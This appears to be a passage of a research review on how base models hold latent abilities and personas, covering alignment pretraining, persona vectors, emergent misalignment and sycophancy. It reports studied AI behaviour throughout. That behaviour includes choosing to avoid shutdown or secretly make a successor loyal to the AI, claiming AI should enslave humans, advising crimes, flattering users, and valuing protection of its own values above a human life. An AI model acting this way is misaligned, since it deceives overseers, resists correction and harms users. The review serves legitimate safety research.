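The two Qwen models had all the necessary skills, but without examples that combined them, they never produced a complete solution and never improved. This is expected, because the training compares several replies to the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so it has nothing to reinforce if they all fail. Once a model sometimes succeeded, the rewards could greatly raise pass@64.

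Gemma is only an apparent exception. It failed all 150 test problems in 64 tries each and still improved, but according to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reward training. At that rate, there is about a 64 percent chance that a set of 150 problems would contain none it could solve. The test therefore missed a rare ability, which is the kind of error Gwern's rule describes.

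Qu also found an ability that a direct test missed. Copies that had learned F separately but had seen G only in 300 combined examples scored almost zero when asked to perform G alone. But they sometimes used G correctly in a complete solution, and reward training raised their single-try accuracy to between 17 and 40 percent.

If a model never solves a problem on its own, reward training has no successes to reinforce, but a little help may produce some. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher to guide the model on a small number of problems slightly too hard for it. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reward training did. However, the new solutions came partly from the teacher, so the method is somewhat like distillation.

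### What "latent" should mean

Much of this dispute is about whether making a model more reliable at steps it can already do counts as giving it a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 1,250 tries, so 128 tries would usually miss it. If reward training raises the rate for each step to 95 percent, the model will succeed 36 percent of the time. The same change could be described as making existing steps more probable or as enabling the model to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

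Yue and colleagues point out that even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries. A probability above zero is therefore too weak a test of whether an ability is latent. Qu instead asks whether a model produces complete solutions within a feasible number of tries. The claim that an ability is latent can then be tested if the tester states the number of tries, the prompt and the sampling settings in advance and compares the result with guessing.

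Failures can then count as evidence too. If a model fails in all of n independent tries, its success rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. That limit is nearly 5 percent after 64 failures and about 0.3 percent after 1,024. It applies only to the prompt and settings tested. Someone trying to rule out a latent harmful behaviour may need a much lower limit than someone measuring mathematical skill, because even a rare behaviour could appear if a service runs the model millions of times.

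Hints need a limit as well. Qu proposes giving a model the first t steps of a correct solution and measuring H(t), its chance of finishing the rest. H(t) − H(0) measures how much the help contributed. A model that succeeds after a general instruction has shown more ability than one that needs every line but the last. The two-token cue is an unusually small hint because it is the same for every problem and contains no mathematics.

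A test that allows further training should limit both the amount and the content of that training, because worked solutions can teach the ability the test is meant to reveal. A useful control is a second model that gets the same training but had less pretraining relevant to the skill. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught the skill. In Zhang's experiment, identical reward training succeeded when the new setting made up 1 percent of the pretraining text and failed when it made up 0.1 percent, so the successful models must have already learned something relevant in pretraining.

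## Where harmful and helpful characters come from

A base model may be able to play characters that it seldom plays, just as it may be able to solve problems that it seldom solves. If a chatbot threatens its users, post-training may have taught it to do so, or the network may have learned the character from ordinary text in pretraining and post-training may have failed to suppress it. One way to tell which is to change only what a model reads in pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*.

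### Changing what a model reads about AI

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a keyword filter to remove the 9 percent of the text that seemed to be about AI. They trained two others on ordinary text plus about 1 percent machine-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

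The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one "misaligned" action that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive people. In one question, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators.

Because a base model may not answer a chat question, the researchers wrote the questions as multiple choice. Each prompt began "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", listed the actions as A and B, and ended with "Answer: (", so a letter was the natural next token. All the models had been trained on many multiple-choice questions near the end of pretraining. Small models often pick whichever option comes first, so the researchers used four layouts, put the options in both orders, and averaged the eight results.

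The machine-written documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last two rows are for models trained on the extra documents only in a final stage that made up about 1 percent of pretraining.

| Pretraining text | Base model, matching questions | Base model, other questions | Post-trained, matching questions | Post-trained, other questions |
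|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Most AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Badly behaved AI, final stage only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AI, final stage only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |

Documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate at which the base model chose misaligned options from 45 to 9 percent, and the effect carried over to questions without matching documents. This is strong evidence that pretraining text can give a base model expectations about how an AI will act. The 45 percent is weaker evidence that ordinary text makes models harmful, because guessing would give 50 percent. But removing most of the text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points, so that text seems to push the model towards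 the misaligned options.

The effect depended on what the documents were about. Old novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion helped much less than documents about high-stakes choices. The main documents hardly changed the models' scores on a test of ordinary personality traits such as extraversion, so they seem to have taught the models how an AI acts in certain situations more than a generally good character.

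Every prompt also told the model that it was an AI, so the results cover only that persona and don't show how the same models would continue a story about a human embezzler. The researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run for each kind of text, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

### How much survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, on about 2 million example conversations and 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Before post-training, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions 35.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary model on the matching questions. Most of that gap remained afterwards, at 28.6 points, or 24.2 when the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

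Harmful effects persisted less through post-training than helpful ones. The base model trained on documents about badly behaved AI only at the end of pretraining was 28.8 points worse than the ordinary one, but 6.5 points worse after post-training. The model trained on such documents throughout pretraining was better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out of a model, as Li and colleagues found with text from 4chan.

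Leading companies use far more post-training than this, including reinforcement learning, which could reduce the remaining differences. But the differences survived another 730 million tokens of training on programming and multiple-choice exercises, after which the models made misaligned choices about as often as before.

### When trait directions appear

A model's answers show which character it produces by default, but the network may also represent others. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor in copies of the base model OLMo-3-7B saved at 17 points during pretraining.

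A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so the researchers described characters instead of telling the model to be evil. One prompt introduced Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and then described a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. Another prompt described a harmless character. The model continued both, and the researchers used a second model to select the coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. They computed the trait's direction from the difference between the two sets' average activations, then steered the model along it while it answered neutral prompts.

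The first usable steering directions appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining. Steering toward "evil" reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering toward "humorous" was still weak at the end of pretraining. The directions may have formed earlier than these measurements show, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

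Directions from early in pretraining also steered the post-trained OLMo model, although the directions changed considerably during training. The cosine similarity between the earliest usable directions and the final ones was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0, so the early directions were rough versions of the later ones.

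The evidence from Moskvoretskii and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that pretraining "sets the persona" and post-training only adjusts its strength. The direction came from text in which the prompt asked for an evil character, so finding it shows that the network can represent evil behaviour and use that representation in its output. Any model that predicts fiction well needs some way to tell villains from heroes. The finding does not show how often the unsteered base model would write as an evil character without being asked to.

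### The Assistant direction in base models

The helpful assistant character also seems to come partly from pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* steered base models, as described earlier, along a direction found by having post-trained models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The researchers subtracted the average activation for these roles from the average for the models' normal replies. Steering the post-trained models in this direction made harmful answers to role-play prompts less common.

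To learn what the direction represented before post-training, the researchers added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They started texts with phrases such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as" and sampled 400 continuations of each at each steering strength. Under stronger steering, both models' continuations more often described supportive or professional work, such as that of a therapist or consultant, and less often a religious or spiritual purpose. They also more often described the speaker as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's continuations less often described the speaker as outgoing or anxious, and Llama's less often as creative or curious.

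*The Assistant Axis* takes this as evidence that the assistant inherits much of its character from helpful humans in the training text and acquires the idea of being an AI later. The experiment supports the first claim well, because the base models had never had assistant training and the openings didn't mention a profession. But the direction came from post-trained models. Its effect on a base model shows that the base model already had something related to the Assistant, but not that the base model would treat this as one character without steering.

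### Building a persona from the start

If the assistant is made from characters in the pretraining text, a developer could write a suitable character into that text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, from August 2026, tried this with models of up to 3 billion weights, trained on up to 500 billion tokens. Another language model inserted a short first-person comment into about a tenth of the documents that judged the preceding text against a written set of values. Half of these documents were harmful and half harmless, by token count. A marker before each comment showed that the assistant was speaking. The comments made up about half a percent of the training text.

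The researchers compared models trained on these comments throughout pretraining with models trained on the same comments only near the end. All the models then had the same post-training on answers in the new persona's style. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the 3-billion-weight model with early comments chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. For models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

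These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose late documents had the largest effects on base models. This may be partly because the comparison here was made after post-training, when Tice's early and late documents about good behaviour also led to similar scores. The tests also differed. Tice's documents described AIs in much the same situations as the questions, and a model may learn such specific expectations faster than it learns values that apply to unfamiliar dilemmas.

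The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training that matched the persona. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers post-trained the model on the original answers to the same prompts. But some of what the model had learned in pretraining carried over on its own. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the written values, the model with early comments still cited that article about a fifth as often as before, while a model without the comments never cited it.

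Further training easily undid the models' refusals. Before training on 60,000 chemistry examples, one set of harmful requests succeeded about 2 percent of the time. Afterward, it succeeded between 20 and 60 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry training prevented this. The models with early comments also did worse on the dilemmas after the chemistry training, but they still did better than the others.

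The study's conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining" is too strong. The study tested one fairly short form of post-training on small models, and more or better post-training might have had the same effect as the early comments.

### Emergent misalignment

The experiments so far changed pretraining, but a small amount of training afterwards can also bring out a harmful character. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, a post-trained model, to write code with security flaws. In an example of emergent misalignment, the model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans. Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study (2026) gives the rate of bad behavior as about 20 percent on a selected set of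 questions, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching code is just as faulty, but writing it doesn't suggest bad intentions, so the flaws alone don't explain the effect. This fits the persona selection model's idea that training acts as evidence about the character who is writing.

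In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly.

The researchers also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with rewards for bad answers. Example answers written by another model might carry traces of a villain's personality, but a reward is just a number, with no personality to copy. The model still became broadly misaligned, which suggests that it already had a harmful character that the rewards strengthened. The written reasoning of some of the trained models included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

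### A toxic persona in ordinary text

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, as the chess study did, to separate the model's activations into features. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They then found the features whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, and steered the model along 1,000 of them to see which affected its behaviour.

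They called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and reducing it made the misaligned versions behave better. In ordinary web text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreak prompts that tell a chatbot to play a role. Several other features with strong effects were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

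This is good evidence that emergent misalignment strengthens a feature the model also uses to process ordinary text about bad people. But the steering experiments used post-trained versions of GPT-4o, so they don't directly show what the feature does in the base model. The feature's name is also an interpretation, based on the passages that activate it most.

The feature could give early warning of misalignment. When 5 percent of the training answers were bad, its activity had risen substantially, although measured misalignment was still zero. The change in behaviour was also easy to reverse, at least on the surface. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code from 15 percent to almost zero.

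A low score doesn't guarantee that the tendency is gone. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Some misalignment returned when the prompt resembled the original coding examples. In dispositional terms, the later training had partly masked the tendency instead of removing it.

### Does narrow training only undo safety training?

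A simpler explanation is that bad examples erode what post-training added, and the model moves back towards its base version. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours this account, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) offers some support for it. The second study trained models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code. Models that behaved better at the start tended to lose more of that good behaviour (r = −0.60). The study links this to an earlier finding that the activations of misaligned models become more like those of base models. The correlation is weak evidence, though, because a model that behaves well has more good behaviour to lose. The effect also varied between models and between training runs of the same model.

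Harmful training appears to do more than remove safety training, because it also changes models that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had ordinary post-training but had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before further training, it scored 7 percent on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After training on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the normal version did. When they trained o3-mini using rewards, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the normal one.

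Removing refusals can't fully explain why models become misaligned after training on insecure code. A helpful-only model still has an assistant persona from post-training, so it can't stand in for a base model. But base models can also become misaligned after this training, which is harder to explain as a loss of post-training.

Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI gives little protection against later misalignment. Tice and colleagues further trained the post-trained versions of their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, including the one that had read about well-behaved AI. After the financial training, that model recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers could learn from its earlier good scores which character it produced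 by default, but little about how easily training could bring out another one.

### Human-written villains

If harmful characters come from human writing, further training on such writing might bring them out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on post-trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first produced emergent misalignment the usual way, by training the models on machine-written bad advice, and looked for features that could cause it. Steering Gemma 3 27B along a single feature made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after training on bad advice.

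The researchers then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most. They found descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. For three of the models, they selected up to 1,000 of the most relevant documents, paired each with a suitable user question, and trained the model to answer with the lightly cleaned document.

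Training on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 percent, in a version of Gemma 3 that gave incoherent replies 32 percent of the time. But training Gemma 3 on questions and answers that another language model wrote, using the same documents as inspiration, raised its rate to 10.4 percent, with fewer than 10 percent of its replies incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents led to a rate of 4.0 percent, so the subject mattered as well as the format.

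The result is evidence against the idea that training on text about villains is enough to turn an assistant into one. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the villains come from human writing, because a thousand documents at the end of training are very different from the billions of words in which a network first learns about characters, and a web page is an odd reply to a user. Vetter and colleagues suggest that machine-written answers work by attaching a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. Training on malicious answers written by people would help show whether the format or the machine-written wording causes the effect.

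### When characters become harder to tell apart

All these explanations assume that the network keeps its collection of characters and changes which one it plays. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the collection itself also deteriorates. They had four post-trained models play 100 ordinary people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code.

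Training on insecure code pushed the answers towards the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers before training, 48 percent after training on secure code, and 73 percent after training on insecure code. The characters also became less consistent. The insecure version's ten answers differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two combinations for the secure version and none for the original.

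GPT-4o still got every answer right in a simple task that asked for numbers in the same format, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the change. The original models rated caring and fairness low when they played toxic characters. Most of the misaligned models, answering without a role, rated both highly, which suggests they weren't simply answering as villains.

Costa and Vicente also looked inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B, as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions the activations varied along with the participation ratio

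PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, PR is 10, and if it all lies along one, PR is 1. In the final layer, PR was 10.5 percent lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 7 points of that drop went beyond the change from secure code. Averaged over all the layers, the extra drop was only half a point.

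Much of the instability isn't specific to harmful training. The measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 percent after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code. The internal measurements come from one training run of each kind. The study makes a reasonable case that harmful training damages a model's ability to play distinct characters, but it doesn't show that this damage causes the malicious answers.

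Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment that could test whether a change of character is enough to explain emergent misalignment. A researcher could train a model on insecure code while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in each role. A change of character would be enough if the assistant still became malicious while its other characters stayed distinct and consistent.

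## What stays the same when the prompt changes

Changing the prompt often affects the output far more than changing the model does. Models could still have tendencies of their own, because a small difference between two models may persist under every prompt. Researchers can look for such differences by giving several models the same prompts and estimating how much of the variation in their scores comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

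### Splitting the variation

Suppose two models take a politeness test under two prompts, with these scores out of 100.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 65 | 25 | 45 |

The variance is the average squared distance of the four scores from 45, which is (15² + 25² + 25² + 15²) / 4, or 425. The prompt averages are each 20 points from 45, so the prompts account for 20² = 400, or 94 percent of the variance. The model averages are each 5 points from 45, so the models account for only 5² = 25, or 6 percent, even though B scores 10 points higher than A under both prompts.

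The percentages also depend on which prompts the experimenter chooses. Under two milder prompts, A might score 45 and 35, and B 55 and 45. The difference between the models would then account for half of the variance, although B would still lead by 10 points.

Real models may also respond differently to the same prompt, which adds a third part to the total:

total variance = model + prompt + interaction

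If model A scored 60 for politeness on the first prompt and 20 on the second, while model B scored 20 and 60, both models and both prompts would average 40. All the variance would come from the interaction between model and prompt, and neither model would be more polite in general.

*EigenBench* compares the effects of model and persona on kindness scores for five post-trained models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered questions from Reddit under a neutral prompt and as a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate assistant. The 25 combinations of model and persona then judged one another's answers for kindness, with the source of each answer hidden. The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the scores and the model for 21 percent.

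The study takes the 21 percent as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. This is weak evidence, because its formula has only two parts:

Var(T) = Var(E[T | m]) + E[Var(T | m)]

T is the kindness score and m is the model. The first term is the variance between the models' averages, and the second is the average variance within each model. The second term includes the interaction between model and persona, so not all of the 79 percent is a consistent effect of the personas. Chance could also produce much of the 21 percent. If the 25 scores were unrelated random numbers, differences between the models' averages would still account for about 17 percent of the variance on average. That figure would be lower if the personas affected every model in the same way. It would be better evidence of stable dispositions if the same models scored highest under every persona.

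Changing the questions tests stability more directly. With no added persona, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of the five models on all three sets of questions, but Grok 4 ranged from second to fourth. The models' ratings of their own kindness poorly predicted how they were judged. In a comparison of eight models, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score but came sixth, and Claude 4 Sonnet came third despite giving itself the lowest score.

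### Do base models agree with the user?

The best-known dispute over a default tendency in base models concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever view the user expresses. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion weights. In one prompt, a user introduces herself as a language researcher, says she disagrees that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track, and asks whether the assistant agrees with that claim. The model must choose "Agree" or "Disagree". Over many such questions, a model with no leaning towards the user's view would match it about half the time.

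Larger models matched the user's view much more often. The amount of training on human preferences made little difference, and the effect appeared even in models with no such training, which the paper calls pretrained models. Perez and colleagues suggested that models learn this from places like Reddit, where people often talk to others who share their views.

The result surprised nostalgebraist because nothing in the prompt indicates that this assistant is a flatterer. A model that infers who is speaking should allow for assistants who disagree. When nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models, the base models davinci and davinci-002 both matched the user's view about 54 percent of the time, and they did not become more sycophantic with size. The post-trained models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic. A commenter with access to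 the GPT-4 base model reported 56.7 percent on 1,000 questions, a small effect but too far above 50 percent to be chance.

One of several proposed explanations for the conflict was that Perez and colleagues had counted how often the agreeable answer was more likely, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. A model that gives the agreeable answer a probability of 55 percent on every question would score 100 percent by the first measure and 55 percent by the second. But when nostalgebraist counted the same way as Perez and colleagues, the results were very similar.

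Anthropic's prompt also differed in ending with the assistant saying "I believe the best answer is". Adding these words raised davinci's figure from 53.7 to 56.7 percent and lowered davinci-002's from 53.5 to 52.6 percent, so they don't explain the gap either.

A third possibility was that Anthropic's models with zero steps were not pure base models. In earlier work, the company had trained models to behave as though every prompt followed fourteen sample conversations with a polite assistant, which might well have taught them that assistants agree with people. Perez replied that the study had not used this technique, so this possibility has little support.

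The remaining possible explanations are the training text and the prompt. Websites differ in how much their users agree or argue, so models trained on different mixtures may expect different replies. Perez also acknowledged that the study had used only one kind of prompt, and that it might have been more accurate to attribute the behaviour to the model and the prompt together. However, nostalgebraist used nearly the same prompt and got a different result, so the prompt can't explain that difference. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) also used the same template and found substantial sycophancy in large PaLM base models, and more after instruction tuning. The difference between companies' base models is therefore probably real, but nobody has shown what causes it.

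### Two kinds of sycophancy

Openly available models now let researchers measure sycophancy at each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested the SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 model families with the questions from Perez and colleagues. In each family, the base model had the lowest sycophancy score. Some of the base models' answers were malformed, and an incoherent answer can't count as agreement, so the researchers also calculated the scores without those answers.

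In other tests in the same study, however, all the base models often gave wrong answers to mathematics and medical questions to agree with the user. They also tended to accept the user's framing of a problem. But they validated users' emotions and avoided direct advice much more often after they had trained on example conversations.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) helps explain the mixed results by separating two behaviours in 13 models from five families. Deference, in which a claim in the prompt moves the model's answer towards that claim, occurred in every base model. Capitulation, in which the model abandons an answer it has already given when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding about capitulation covers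 only the base models in which the researchers could measure it.

The study also separated how far a claim moves an answer from how firmly the model held that answer beforehand. A claim that lowers the probability of the right answer by 10 percentage points will reverse a preference of 55 to 45 but not one of 95 to 5. Counting changed answers would therefore make the less certain model look much more sycophantic, even though the claim moved both models equally. When the user's objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firm answers as often as weak ones, so uncertainty can't fully explain why they gave in.

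A base model can defer to a claim in the prompt without any wish to please, because text that quotes a reliable source usually goes on to agree with it. The claim is therefore evidence about what comes next. The base models also ranked sources in the same order as their post-trained descendants did. This supports attributing to base models a disposition to follow claims in the prompt, but not a general tendency to flatter. Knowing that Alice likes recent research helps much less in predicting what an assistant will say than a factual claim does.

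Post-training affects some kinds of sycophancy more than others. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked a post-trained model with 52 billion weights through reinforcement learning. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback and answers to suit the user, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

### What models write with almost no prompt

Sycophancy tests give the model an opinion to agree with, but an experimenter can also look for tendencies without such a cue by removing nearly everything from the prompt. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models 36 openings in six styles, without the usual chat formatting. The openings included "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", and some were only punctuation. The models wrote up to 4,096 tokens per sample, producing 256,000 samples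 in all. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, labelled each sample by topic. To check for bias, the researchers had Claude and Gemini models also label about an eighth of the samples, and the overall pattern was similar.

All 16 models were post-trained. They came from four families, whose shares of some topics were as follows.

| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Other common material |
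|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | Under 0.05% | Competition-style algorithm problems |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | Multiple-choice exam questions |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | Fortran programs |
| Llama | Lowest of the four | 1.9% | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) |

The families also differed in how advanced their text was. Another model rated 68 percent of GPT-OSS's programming samples as advanced or expert, compared with 28 percent of Llama's. A simple classifier identified the family from a single sample 80 percent of the time, whereas always guessing Qwen, the largest family, would be right about 44 percent.

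The openings contain nothing about programming or religion, so these topics are good examples of default tendencies. Kwon and Zou split the openings into two halves with the same mix of styles to check whether the results depended on particular openings, and the topic shares were very similar in both. But the style did matter, because even a few words suggest a type of document. Programming and mathematics were among the most common topics after conversational, step-by-step and punctuation-only openings, while openings such as "This article presents" led to more medicine and biology.

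The chat format also has a large effect. When 14 models wrote a metaphor about time in the chat format, most compared it to a river or a weaver. Without the format, they also compared it to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. Testing only the chat format would have missed much of what these models can write.

These defaults also don't measure what a model can do. Less than 0.2 percent of GPT-OSS's samples were about law, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the other models on legal tests.

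The study can't show where the defaults came from. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen trained on many exam questions, and the experiments with documents about AI showed that pretraining text can set defaults. But these models also had extensive post-training, and some of its effects appear even without the chat format. In 6.8 percent of samples, the model got stuck repeating a phrase, and 28 percent of Qwen's repetitive samples contained polite phrases such as "let me know" or "feel free to". Giving the same 36 openings to base models and their post-trained versions would show which topics are more common after each stage of training. The closest evidence from a base model so far is that GPT-2 occasionally produced toxic text when given only a start marker.

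### Values during a conversation

Questionnaires can show whether a model expresses the same values after different conversations. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models, both base and post-trained. Each model had a short conversation with a copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, then answered a 40-item questionnaire used in psychology. The questionnaire measures ten values, including tradition, power and benevolence.

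The researchers first gave the models no character to play and checked whether each one put the ten values in a similar order after every topic. A correlation of 1 means the order never changed, and 0 means the orders were unrelated. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, scored 0.84, while the base models Qwen-72B and Llama 2 70B scored 0.73 and 0.17. Every post-trained model was steadier than its base version. For example, the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 0.47.

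This is some of the best evidence that a base model can express steady values without an assigned character. But the steadiness varies greatly between base models. The conversations were also formatted as a chatbot talking to a user, so Qwen-72B's high score may reflect the values it associates with a chatbot, and it might express others in a short story or a forum thread.

Kovač and colleagues then had the models play 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction and 50 real people. They ranked the characters on each value and measured how similar the rankings were across conversation topics. If the rankings are stable, a model that scores higher on benevolence as Gandalf than as an orc after a chat about chess should also do so after a joke. Mixtral-Instruct was again the most stable model, but its average correlation was only 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. In studies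 of people, the corresponding correlation was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, even though the tests were years apart.

As the conversation grew from 3 to 43 messages, Mixtral's correlation for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, but the order of the ten values within each character stayed about as steady from topic to topic as before. Both results can hold because the characters became more alike, with Gandalf's and the orc's answers moving toward the same set of values. The researchers suspect that training as an assistant causes this drift, but they tested long role play only in this one post-trained model.

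Questionnaire answers also poorly predicted what the characters did. In one task, each character decided how many coins to give a beggar. In the steadier models, more benevolent characters gave more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even in Mixtral-Instruct.

### Question order and wording

Other studies find that smaller changes also affect the answers. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) tested more than two dozen post-trained models on personality questionnaires, using 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. In the main tests the models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling couldn't explain any differences in their answers.

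Larger models gave steadier answers, but even models with over 400 billion weights gave answers with a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the basis for "genuine behavioral consistency". That conclusion seems too strong, because a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has a standard deviation of 0.3, and many people would consider such a model fairly steady.

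Changing the order of the questions also changed the context for each one, because the models could usually see their earlier answers. Models with more than 50 billion parameters answered more consistently when they could see those answers, while many smaller ones answered much less consistently. Reasoning before answering usually made a model's answers more variable, apparently because the model reached different justifications in different runs.

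Some tendencies nonetheless held across all the models. When playing a helpful assistant, larger models described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less manipulative than smaller ones did. A model's average personality score can therefore be informative even when its answers to individual questions are unreliable.

### The same choice in a different setting

Paraphrasing a prompt leaves the task unchanged, but users give models very different tasks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five post-trained models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no setting specified. None of these prompts told the model to be a different person.

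In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of settings and tested whether the choices differed significantly. They did in 37 percent of the 300 comparisons. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B was also 37 percent. Paraphrasing the question produced a significant difference in 10 percent of comparisons. Changing the temperature did so in 5 percent, about what chance alone would produce, so temperature had no clear effect.

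The second experiment used 50 possible outcomes, such as receiving money, saving a life in a particular region, curing Alzheimer's disease or preventing the model's own shutdown. The overall ranking was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the school essay setting placed preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death when the death was in any of six of the seven world regions. The same was true for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

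Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This measure can exaggerate small changes, because "no change" has a value of zero and dividing by a value near zero gives a very large ratio. Comparing lives only with 1 million or 100 million dollars avoids most of this problem, and the rates still varied by a factor of almost two.

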